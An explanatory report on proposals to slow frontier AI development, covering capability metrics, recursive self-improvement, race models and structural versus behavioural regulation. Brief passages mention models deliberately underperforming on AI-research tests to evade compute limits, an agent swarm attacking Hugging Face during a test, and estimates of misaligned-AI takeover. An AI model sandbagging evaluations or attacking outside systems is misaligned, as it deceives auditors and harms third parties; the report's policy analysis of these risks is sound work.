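# Structural Controls on the Pace of AI Development

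## What it means to govern the pace of AI development

Governing the pace of AI development means deliberately influencing how soon the most capable AI systems are built. These systems, called frontier models, are at or near the highest general capability yet reached. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For most of the field's history, the pace depended on how much money, hardware and talent each company could gather and on what its rivals were doing, and nobody deliberately set it. The pace became a policy issue in 2026, when employees and some chief executives of these companies, along with outside researchers, argued that governments should have the means to slow the work down.

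Their proposals attach to different points in the making of a model, so those points come first.

### How a frontier model comes about

Researchers start work on a new model by training small models to compare designs, data mixtures and training recipes, and they extrapolate from the results to estimate how a much larger run will perform. The large run is called pretraining. The model processes an enormous body of text, predicting each fragment from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the error. This can take months on many thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text but is poor at carrying out tasks.

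Reinforcement learning then improves the model. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem, a grader (often a program) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In the next stage, internal deployment, the company uses the model to write code and run experiments, often before any customer sees it. Public release comes last. The stages overlap, since companies keep training a model after releasing it and use one model to produce training data for the next.

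Compute, the computing power used at every stage of AI development, is the easiest to count of the inputs that set its pace. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, divides a company's compute among serving outside customers, safety research, and capabilities research, which includes training, experiments and running AIs that help with both. Serving customers means running finished models, or inference, which earns money but doesn't improve the next model. Human researchers are another input, because someone has to decide which experiments get the chips. Algorithms are a third, since a better training method gets more ability out of the same hardware. The newest input is AI labour, meaning models that do part of the researchers' work, and it competes with training for chips.

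Each step up in AI capability takes multiplicatively more compute, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls back less than one might expect. If, for illustration, each step takes ten times the compute of the last, a company that loses half its compute falls back by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a step, and one that loses 90% falls back a whole step. A limit on compute therefore has to be severe to slow a company much, at least if nothing else changes.

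### Pacing, pauses, bans and delayed releases

The AI Futures Project defines pacing as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed", whether in one country or internationally. *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, a November 2026 essay by the policy analyst Anton Leicht, describes it as choosing how fast development proceeds, faster where people are comfortable with security and resilience and slower where more acceleration would overwhelm institutions. The first definition is easier to turn into a rule because it includes a capability threshold and a geographic scope. Leicht's includes neither, but it allows for speeding up again. Under both definitions, pacing means influencing when developers build systems above a given capability level, without necessarily stopping them.

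A pause is a temporary halt to training or improving frontier models. People who favour pacing disagree about whether it counts as pacing. The AI Futures Project treats it as the most extreme form, since a company required to spend 100% of its compute on inference for outside customers would have none left for training. Even then, some progress would continue, because companies could generate training data ahead of time and human engineers could keep making inference cheaper. Leicht treats a pause as a different and worse idea, because development might resume later from a weaker position. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, excludes it outright in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with third parties confirming that they do. The Institute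 for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calls the term "pacing" vague and notes that it could cover many policy measures.

A ban forbids some class of system or activity until somebody repeals it. Bans and speed limits can also overlap. Leicht thinks an enforced speed limit would in effect ban the most explosive form of AI-driven AI research while leaving ordinary progress legal.

Delaying a model's release is different from pacing AI development. If a company finishes a model in January and the law bars it from selling the model until July, the public gets it six months later, but the company can use it internally from January to build the successor. ChinaTalk does not call this pacing because it does not slow the growth of capabilities. Leicht also distinguishes pacing from safety legislation. Someone might want slower progress so that defenders can keep up but oppose detailed safety requirements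 for companies, or want the requirements without caring about speed.

Governing the pace of AI development need not affect the models people already have. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), written for a lay audience, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as before.

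### Measuring the pace

Governing the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to decide when to tighten or loosen limits. The research organisation Epoch AI builds the index by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale, which lets it compare models that never took the same tests. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, about 150. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), it gave OpenAI's newest model 167. That is a rise of roughly 16 points a year since GPT-5, close to the rate Epoch reports for the period since 2024.

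The points have no meaning outside the scale, though, and the index needs a steady supply of harder tests, because a benchmark can't be used to distinguish the best models once they all get nearly everything right. The index also becomes less trustworthy as more decisions depend on it. A company whose compute limit tightens when its score rises has a reason to keep the score down. The AI Futures Project expects some companies to try, for instance by having their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research, but it thinks auditors could probably catch this. It also wants some of the tests kept private and auditors to see evaluations of internal models, which an index of released models doesn't cover.

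METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It determines how long tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), the best model at the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1, had a horizon of 41 minutes, and a year later the best model that METR had tested had a horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes.

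METR has since estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. The growth rate also depends a good deal on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut recent models' values by up to 20%. The horizon has clearly grown fast, and faster lately, but a legal limit written in hours of METR horizon would be hard to defend at today's frontier.

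In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose perplexity as another gauge. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Altman and Brockman call it their closest approximation of model IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from internal code.

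### Recursive self-improvement

Much of the urgency comes from the newest input, AI labour. In recursive self-improvement, AI models build more capable successors, which can then do the same. The process is full when no human takes part. It is still partial today, since models write software, analyse experiments and help develop future models while humans remain in control, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains. Leicht uses the writer Dean W. Ball's distinction between strong recursion, in which progress becomes runaway, and a weaker form, in which AI-assisted research moves faster than institutions can respond. He thinks the weak form could be enough reason to want a slower pace.

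The available figures on how much AI development AI does come from the companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work. The company also said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code. OpenAI has given no comparable share. It announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

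If AI instantly does a share *f* of the work and people take as long as before on the rest, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is about 1.35 times as fast for *f* = 0.26, 5 times for 0.8, and 20 times for 0.95. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, which is why people who worry about AI speeding up its own development care so much about full automation. The real numbers will differ because work that Claude "leads" is not the same as time saved, researchers can move to whatever AI does badly, and experiments take chips and days no matter who designs them. For research to keep accelerating, the gains from AI must also outpace the growing difficulty of each further improvement, and nobody has shown that they will. According to IFP, rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but how much acceleration would follow is less well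 understood.

In late 2026, a METR report on the acceleration of AI research led many forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #194*. Thezvi thought that some had moved them too far and that the terms under discussion still needed better definitions.

### How pacing became a policy question

Calls to pause or slow AI date back at least to 2023. Amodei thought they made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, and it was unclear how anyone would use the extra time.

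The word "pacing" took hold with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Pachocki and Amodei were among the signatories, who later numbered 1,171. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing, not that anyone use them yet. OpenAI responded that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools, according to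 The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build new AI. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, which he took as a warning about what a more capable swarm could do. The essay came days after an Anthropic scientist resigned over the race between the companies. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly backed him.

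Amodei published an essay within hours of one by Altman and Brockman on 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, as Landymore (2026) noted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation to slow it instead. Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards among the companies, including limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. A day later, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. President Donald Trump has resisted any slowdown, arguing that China would gain.

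Most Americans lean towards slowing AI development. In an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said too fast. In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters already preferred careful development to rapid advancement meant to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

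It is harder to tell from polls how much slower people want AI development to go and what they would give up to slow it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few would stop AI completely and that people generally preferred to slow it down, yet most also said the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the October survey, about eight in ten called it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

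## Systemic risk and the case for limiting speed

Most people who want slower AI development worry about harm to people outside the companies that build it. This is a systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm that spreads through a whole society or system and falls mainly on parties other than the one that causes it. Such harm is hard to contain once it starts because it spreads, and the party that causes it has too little reason to prevent it because others suffer most of the damage.

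### Systemic risk and its neighbours

Legislators and financial regulators use the term "systemic risk" more narrowly. Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act limits it to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced such models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies that build on a model. Whether a risk qualifies depends heavily on its source but not on who bears the loss. If somebody used a small specialised model to make a virus that caused a pandemic, the harm would be systemic in the ordinary sense but outside Article 3(65).

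In a 2009 report to the G20, the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board defined systemic risk in finance as the risk of a disruption to financial services that comes from an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. A bank that fails can't repay other banks. Those banks sell assets to raise cash, prices fall, and banks that never dealt with the first one lose money too. Because the risk comes from these connections, the system can be fragile even if each bank is cautious. The EU AI Act instead treats systemic risk as coming from the model.

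AI could also cause systemic financial harm, even if no model malfunctions and no one misuses one. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models companies that each save money by replacing workers with AI, but together shrink the wages that buy their products. This reduces their profits and pushes them to automate more. Lenders suffer too, because private credit and mortgages depend on steady white-collar pay. Chen presents this as a stress test rather than a forecast, and in some versions new kinds of work absorb the displaced workers.

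A severe accident at one firm is different from a systemic failure. If a model wipes its developer's servers, the loss may be enormous, but the developer bears it and so has a strong incentive to prevent it. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 falls between the two, because it harmed an outside company but no wider breakdown followed.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe described structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argued that people who look only for a system that failed or a person who misused it will miss harm that arises because a technology changes everyone's situation. For example, better AI sensors might let one country find another's nuclear submarines. The second country, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, would have more reason to strike early in a crisis. "Structural" describes where a harm comes from, while "systemic" describes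 how far it spreads and who bears it. If competition leads a carmaker to skip a test and one car crashes as a result, the harm has a structural cause but isn't systemic. A lone attacker with an engineered virus could cause systemic harm without any structural cause.

### The argument for limiting speed

The case for limiting speed rests on three premises: the harm from AI depends on the gap between what models can do and what safeguards can handle, safeguards take time that money can't fully replace, and each developer bears only part of the harm it risks. If these premises hold, developers left alone will go too fast.

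Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress give biology as an example of the gap. They write that today's models can design working viral genomes, and that society may not be able to produce protective equipment and other defences in time to stop an attack. Faster progress may not widen the gap in cybersecurity, because defenders with early access to a new model can find and patch weaknesses before attackers get the model.

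Many people doubt that the risk is large enough to matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) collects some of the estimates. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if companies go at full speed from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. These are judgements about different events, so averaging them would make no sense. Fist and Khan, who favour preparing for pacing, concede that the risks are hard to evaluate on existing evidence.

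Uncertainty about the danger can itself be a reason to go slowly, however. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows formally that it makes sense to start small if a mistake would be irreversible and waiting would reveal more about the danger. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks waiting would reveal nothing.

The claim that safeguards take time has a long history in law, where the "pacing problem" means that technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) traces the idea to work by David Collingridge in 1980 and by Gary Marchant and colleagues in 2011. In the dilemma Collingridge described, a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is expensive. The European Commission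 proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

A government could respond to the pacing problem by trying to make laws faster, so the problem alone does not show that technology should slow down. The argument for limiting speed also depends on the claim that some of the work can't go much faster, however much is spent on it. Legislatures have to debate, and researchers have to train a model, see how it behaves in use, and find out what went wrong before they can try a remedy on the next one.

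One objection is that good safety research needs stronger models, so slower development would also slow the research. Amodei dismissed the 2023 calls for a pause partly for this reason. But the objection counts more against stopping early than against slowing down later, because researchers working at a slower pace still get the stronger models and have longer to study each one. Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that Amodei now believes safety researchers can get much more done with current models than with those of a few years ago. If he is right, an extra month of research would improve safety more now than it would have then.

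Another option is to put more compute into safety research instead of waiting. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates a period of rapid progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, most of it early on, cuts the chance to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested that could also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. Extra compute for safety research can evidently substitute for a good deal of delay. But the comparison only includes rules under which customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period and no capability arrives more than a year late, and a 51% chance of catastrophe is still terrible. The results are a stronger argument against relying on delay alone than against delaying at all.

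The premise about who bears the harm is the least controversial. A company that causes a catastrophe may lose its business, but it doesn't pay for everyone else's losses, because courts can make it pay only what it owns, and only if the courts still function. Developers do have a reason for care, since an AI catastrophe could kill them too. But a developer who accepts a 1% chance of death in return for a fortune imposes the same chance on billions of people who get no fortune.

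Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion may not follow, because developers don't collect all the benefits of their work either. Customers often pay less than a model is worth to them, and a new medicine helps people who never paid an AI company anything. Neglecting these benefits would make developers go too slowly, so they go too fast only if the harm they neglect is larger. Fist and Khan accept that society could lose a great deal if AI slowed, but reply that companies could preserve much of the benefit by moving staff and chips from automated AI research to spreading existing AI and building defences. The delay would still harm patients whose cure needed the stronger model.

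### A race with three developers

Suppose that three developers each gain 2 units by going fast, and that each fast developer adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which each of the three would lose 100 units. For every point of extra risk, each developer loses 1 unit on average (1% of 100). A developer that speeds up therefore gains 2 units and loses 1 on average, whatever the others do.

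| Other developers going fast | Payoff from going slowly | Payoff from going fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1 |
| One | −1 | 0 |
| Two | −2 | −1 |

Going fast is better in every row, so all three developers go fast and each ends at −1. If all had gone slowly, each would have ended at 0. Each developer that goes fast gains 2 units but causes a total loss of 3, 2 of which fall on the other two.

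A promise to go slowly doesn't help, because any developer who breaks it gains 1 unit. A charge of more than 1 unit for going fast would work. So would a rule that binds all three developers, and each of them should welcome it. But an agreement among the developers still wouldn't account for harm to everyone else. If the public stood to lose another 1,000 units in the disaster, each fast developer would add 10 units of expected harm that the table omits.

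Considering only the developers' own interests, the trap exists only when each fast developer adds between two-thirds of a point and two points of risk. If each added half a point, all three would end at +0.5, so racing would be in their interest. If each added three points, a developer that went fast would lose 3 units and gain 2, so each would slow down without any rule. Harm to the public lowers the level of added risk at which racing is bad for society, but not the level at which developers slow down by themselves.

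### What the formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers choose the risk from going fast, which is fixed in the example. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

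A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *es*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity *e* lowers these figures to zero and 60%. Teams take these risks even though a disaster is the worst outcome for all of them.

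Those figures assume that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If every team knows everyone's, the figures rise to 67% and 83%, because a leader with a close rival takes more risk to stay ahead. This doesn't settle whether companies should have to publish what their models can do, because each team in the model chooses only once and can't respond if it sees a rival speeding up. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race over time and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real companies, so the percentages are only illustrations. In the model, though, less enmity never raises the risk.

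Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, the new technology can replace an old one in every sector and improves faster. It may also cause a disaster, after which some sectors using it can't switch back. Those sectors suffer more damage the more powerful the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the least dangerous sectors should adopt first and the rest later. Private firms adopt too early because they consider only their own share of the damage. A tax equal to the expected damage to others would correct this if it could vary by sector. If it can't, the government can improve the outcome by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

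A numerical example in the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, in which case it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce that chance to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. The example also assumes that half of the sectors that use the technology can't switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because the possible damage grows too, and because the loss from a short delay is small compared with very large future gains.

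I'd not put much weight on the 60 years, though.

The example uses a discount rate of 4%, and the model works only if the technology improves more slowly than that. As the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best amount of adoption falls to zero. The 3.8% case is close to that limit, and the explosive growth that worries people most is beyond it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. If people learn mainly from use, faster adoption looks better, as Joshua Gans has argued. The model is about adoption, so it supports limits on use more directly than limits on training.

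Jones (2023) weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his model, AI raises consumption at a rate *g* each year and has a yearly chance *δ* of ending humanity. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as *δ* × *v* is no more than *g*, where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is valued at roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption is roughly $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, the break-even risk is about 1.7% a year.

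In Jones's model, society should shut AI down immediately if the extinction risk is 2% a year. If the risk is 1%, it should continue until people are rich enough that *v* reaches 10, which depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If it loses value slowly (logarithmic utility), they should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after 4.5 years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones calls the 1% and 2% "completely made up". He also finds that much larger risks become acceptable if AI extends lives, and the complaint about forgone benefits is strongest in that case.

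In Jones's simple model, all the growth and risk from AI arrive at once, and the only choice is how much AI to use. Going slowly therefore doesn't make AI any safer. The model can help decide whether to stop, but it gives no reason to approach the same stopping point slowly.

Gan's model of competing companies deals with speed directly. Three companies each choose what share of compute to spend on capabilities research during the period that the AI Futures Project's 75% refers to. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, and arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan works out how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before it is worth accepting. For the three companies acting together, the answer is the discount rate *r*, or 0.25% a month. For a company in a race, it is

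*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *κ* is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, that is about 8.3% a month, or 33 times as much.

| Case | Compute for capabilities research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
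| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is severe because modest cuts do little. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.1, partly because compute keeps doubling every six months. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. If all three raise their safety research from 5% to 25% of compute but remain free to choose their speed, they race harder, and the chance falls only to 53.6%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, would not slow the race. However, the companies would slow to the common pace if each published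 its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and incompletely, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

Gan assumes the racing speed rather than deriving it from evidence. He supposes that racing companies spend half their compute on capabilities research and sets *κ* to produce that result, so the model can't show that the prize is what drives real companies. The 69-month length is also not the right one for society, since the common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff and leaves out their customers and the public. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still cuts it to 3.8%, but the prize explains less than half of the difference on average.

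### How much safety a month buys

In Gan's model, slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people to each generation of dangerous models for longer. Which effect is larger depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this.

He uses a value at which a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement about a somewhat different policy. At that value, a year of safety research at the usual 5% of compute reduces every later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add exposure, and neither the racing companies nor a common rule would slow development.

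Whether to limit speed at all, and by how much, therefore depends on an unmeasured number. Jones's choice between running AI for decades and shutting it down also depends on one, the yearly risk, and the answer changes somewhere between 1% and 2%. The length of Acemoglu and Lensman's delay depends on another, how fast people learn about the danger. The claim that competition makes companies too impatient requires only a positive discount rate and at least two companies. Each company then demands a larger safety gain from a month's delay than the group would, so if delay does improve safety, a race will tend to lose some of that improvement.

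Better evidence on the productivity of safety research would also reduce the value that customers lose to caution. In one of Gan's scenarios, a regulator promises both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay. Customers give up 13% of the value of five years of AI services if the regulator can count on only about the lowest productivity at which both promises can hold, but 4.1% if it knows that productivity is at Gan's assumed value.

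## Structural controls and behavioural requirements

A government that wants slower or safer AI development can choose between two kinds of rule. Structural controls limit a developer's inputs, options or timing, however careful or well-intentioned it is. For example, a law might forbid any company to use more than a tenth of its chips for capabilities research. Behavioural requirements leave the developer's options open but prescribe how it must act, such as by requiring every company to report accidents or to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

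### Origins in merger control and banking

The terms "structural" and "behavioural" come from competition law. If a merger would hurt competition, the authorities can block it or approve it with conditions. A structural condition requires the companies to sell a business, while a behavioural condition commits them to treating rivals and customers fairly.

The US Department of Justice used both a structural control and a behavioural requirement in 2010, when the concert promoter Live Nation merged with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller. The companies had to sell a ticketing business, Paciolan, and promise not to retaliate for ten years against venues that used another ticket seller. Anyone could check who owned Paciolan, but retaliation was much harder to check. A promoter that keeps a show away from a venue may be punishing it or may have found a better one, and often only the promoter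 knows which. In 2019 the department alleged that Live Nation had repeatedly broken its promise, and the conditions were extended by five and a half years. In 2024 the department sued to break up the company.

Selling a business can fail too. In 2015 the supermarket company Albertsons sold 146 stores to Haggen, a chain with 18, to win approval for its merger with Safeway. The sale was easy to verify, but Haggen filed for bankruptcy within the year and never became the competitor the regulators wanted.

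Bank regulators face a similar choice between structural and behavioural rules. In the United States, the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Britain's ring-fencing rules, in force since 2019, are milder. A large bank may do both kinds of business, but it must keep household deposits in a separate subsidiary that has its own capital and stays out of most investment banking. Structural rules like these apply however well a bank judges risk. Under the behavioural alternative, supervisors let a bank combine the businesses but examine how it treats customers and manages its risks, including the models it uses to estimate those risks.

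Under risk-weighted rules, the capital a bank must hold depends on those models. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer any. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets and its models give them an average risk weight of 10%, so that they count as only £10 billion. If the bank must hold capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets, it needs £0.8 billion, and a 0.8% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out that capital. A simple leverage limit of 3% of total assets would require £3 billion, whatever risk weights the models produced.

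Kwak (2012) describes the argument over financial regulation that followed the 2008 crisis. Supporters of a simple leverage limit thought it easier to monitor and harder to game, while their opponents thought a complicated world needs complicated rules. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the crisis, had by then produced more than 8,000 pages of rules. International regulators ended up using both approaches, with a leverage limit as a backstop in case the risk weights in the more complicated rules are wrong.

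### When a blunt limit beats a finely tuned rule

In *The Dog and the Frisbee*, Bank of England officials Haldane and Madouros (2012) made a well-known case for simple limits. The physics of a frisbee's flight is complicated, but a dog can catch one by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant. People do the same. Haldane and Madouros argue that regulators trying to catch a financial crisis may also do better with a rule of thumb than with a full model of the financial system.

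Their argument depends on the difference between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. Regulators should tune a rule to every relevant detail if they know the odds. Under uncertainty, that tuning requires them to estimate many quantities from little data, and the resulting model tends to overfit, matching accidents of the past and predicting the future badly. A simple rule ignores some useful information but avoids many of these errors. In Haldane and Madouros's sample of about 100 large banks from before the 2008 crisis, the simple leverage ratio distinguished the banks that later failed from the survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio did.

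Regulators of frontier AI have even less evidence to work from than bank regulators. Banks have failed many times, but no AI model has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate from experience which safeguards would prevent one. This is a good reason to distrust a finely tuned rule, but it doesn't show that any particular simple rule is good. The dog's rule works because keeping a constant angle of gaze leads it to the frisbee, and nobody has shown that a given amount of compute indicates danger as reliably.

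A simple limit also gives companies a reason to shift towards whatever it leaves out. If a bank needs the same capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan, it may as well hold the loan, which pays more. A developer whose training runs are limited might likewise move compute into experiments or generating data. Haldane didn't think simpler rules were enough. In an interview with Rehm a month after the speech, published as *U.K.'s Haldane*, he said he was offering banks simpler rules and less intrusive oversight in exchange for structural reform.

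Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares a limit on an activity with a charge for it. Like a behavioural requirement, a charge leaves the decision with the company, so the comparison helps to explain when a regulator should fix the outcome. If the regulator knew every cost and benefit, a well-chosen charge and a well-chosen limit would give the same result. They differ only when the regulator is unsure and can't change its choice for a while.

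Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply a set number would be inefficient, because some could do it far more cheaply than others. But offering a price for each flight would be worse, because nobody knows how many flights the price would attract, too few would mean disaster, and extra ones would be useless.

The same reasoning applies to a waiting period for new AI models. Suppose that each further month of waiting is worth *b* less than the one before and costs *c* more, and that the regulator underestimates the cost of every month by *e*. If the regulator orders a fixed wait, it will be *e*/(*b* + *c*) months too long. If it instead charges developers for each month they skip, they compare the charge with their true costs, and their wait is *eb*/(*c*(*b* + *c*)) months too short. The error under the charge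 is *b*/*c* times the error under the fixed order, and because the loss to society grows with the square of the error, the loss is (*b*/*c*)² times as large.

The charge does nine times as much damage as the fixed wait if *b* is three times *c*, and one-ninth as much if *c* is three times *b*. For errors with variance *σ*², the charge's average advantage is *σ*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²), which is Weitzman's result.

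The choice between a limit and a charge therefore depends on how suddenly the harm sets in. If defenders need until spring to patch the weaknesses that a new model can exploit, each month of delay before then is worth a great deal, and further delay adds very little. That makes *b* large and favours a fixed wait. If the harm builds gradually, as it might when AI displaces workers a few at a time, a charge may work better, particularly if waiting costs some companies much more than others.

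For Haldane and Madouros, ignorance of the danger favours a limit. In Weitzman's model it doesn't, because a mistake about the benefits of waiting leads to the same loss under a charge as under a limit, provided it is unrelated to the mistake about costs. People who want a hard limit on AI because the danger is unknown are relying on Haldane and Madouros's argument, while those who want one because there may be a point of no return are relying on Weitzman's.

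Weitzman notes that a regulator could in principle do better than either a charge or a limit by issuing a full schedule of instructions, with a different one for every situation. He sets this aside because such a schedule is expensive to draw up, hard to understand, and dependent on facts that often only the producer knows. The nearest equivalent in AI is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. If a developer may proceed only as fast as its safety case allows, its speed depends on evidence about its system, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

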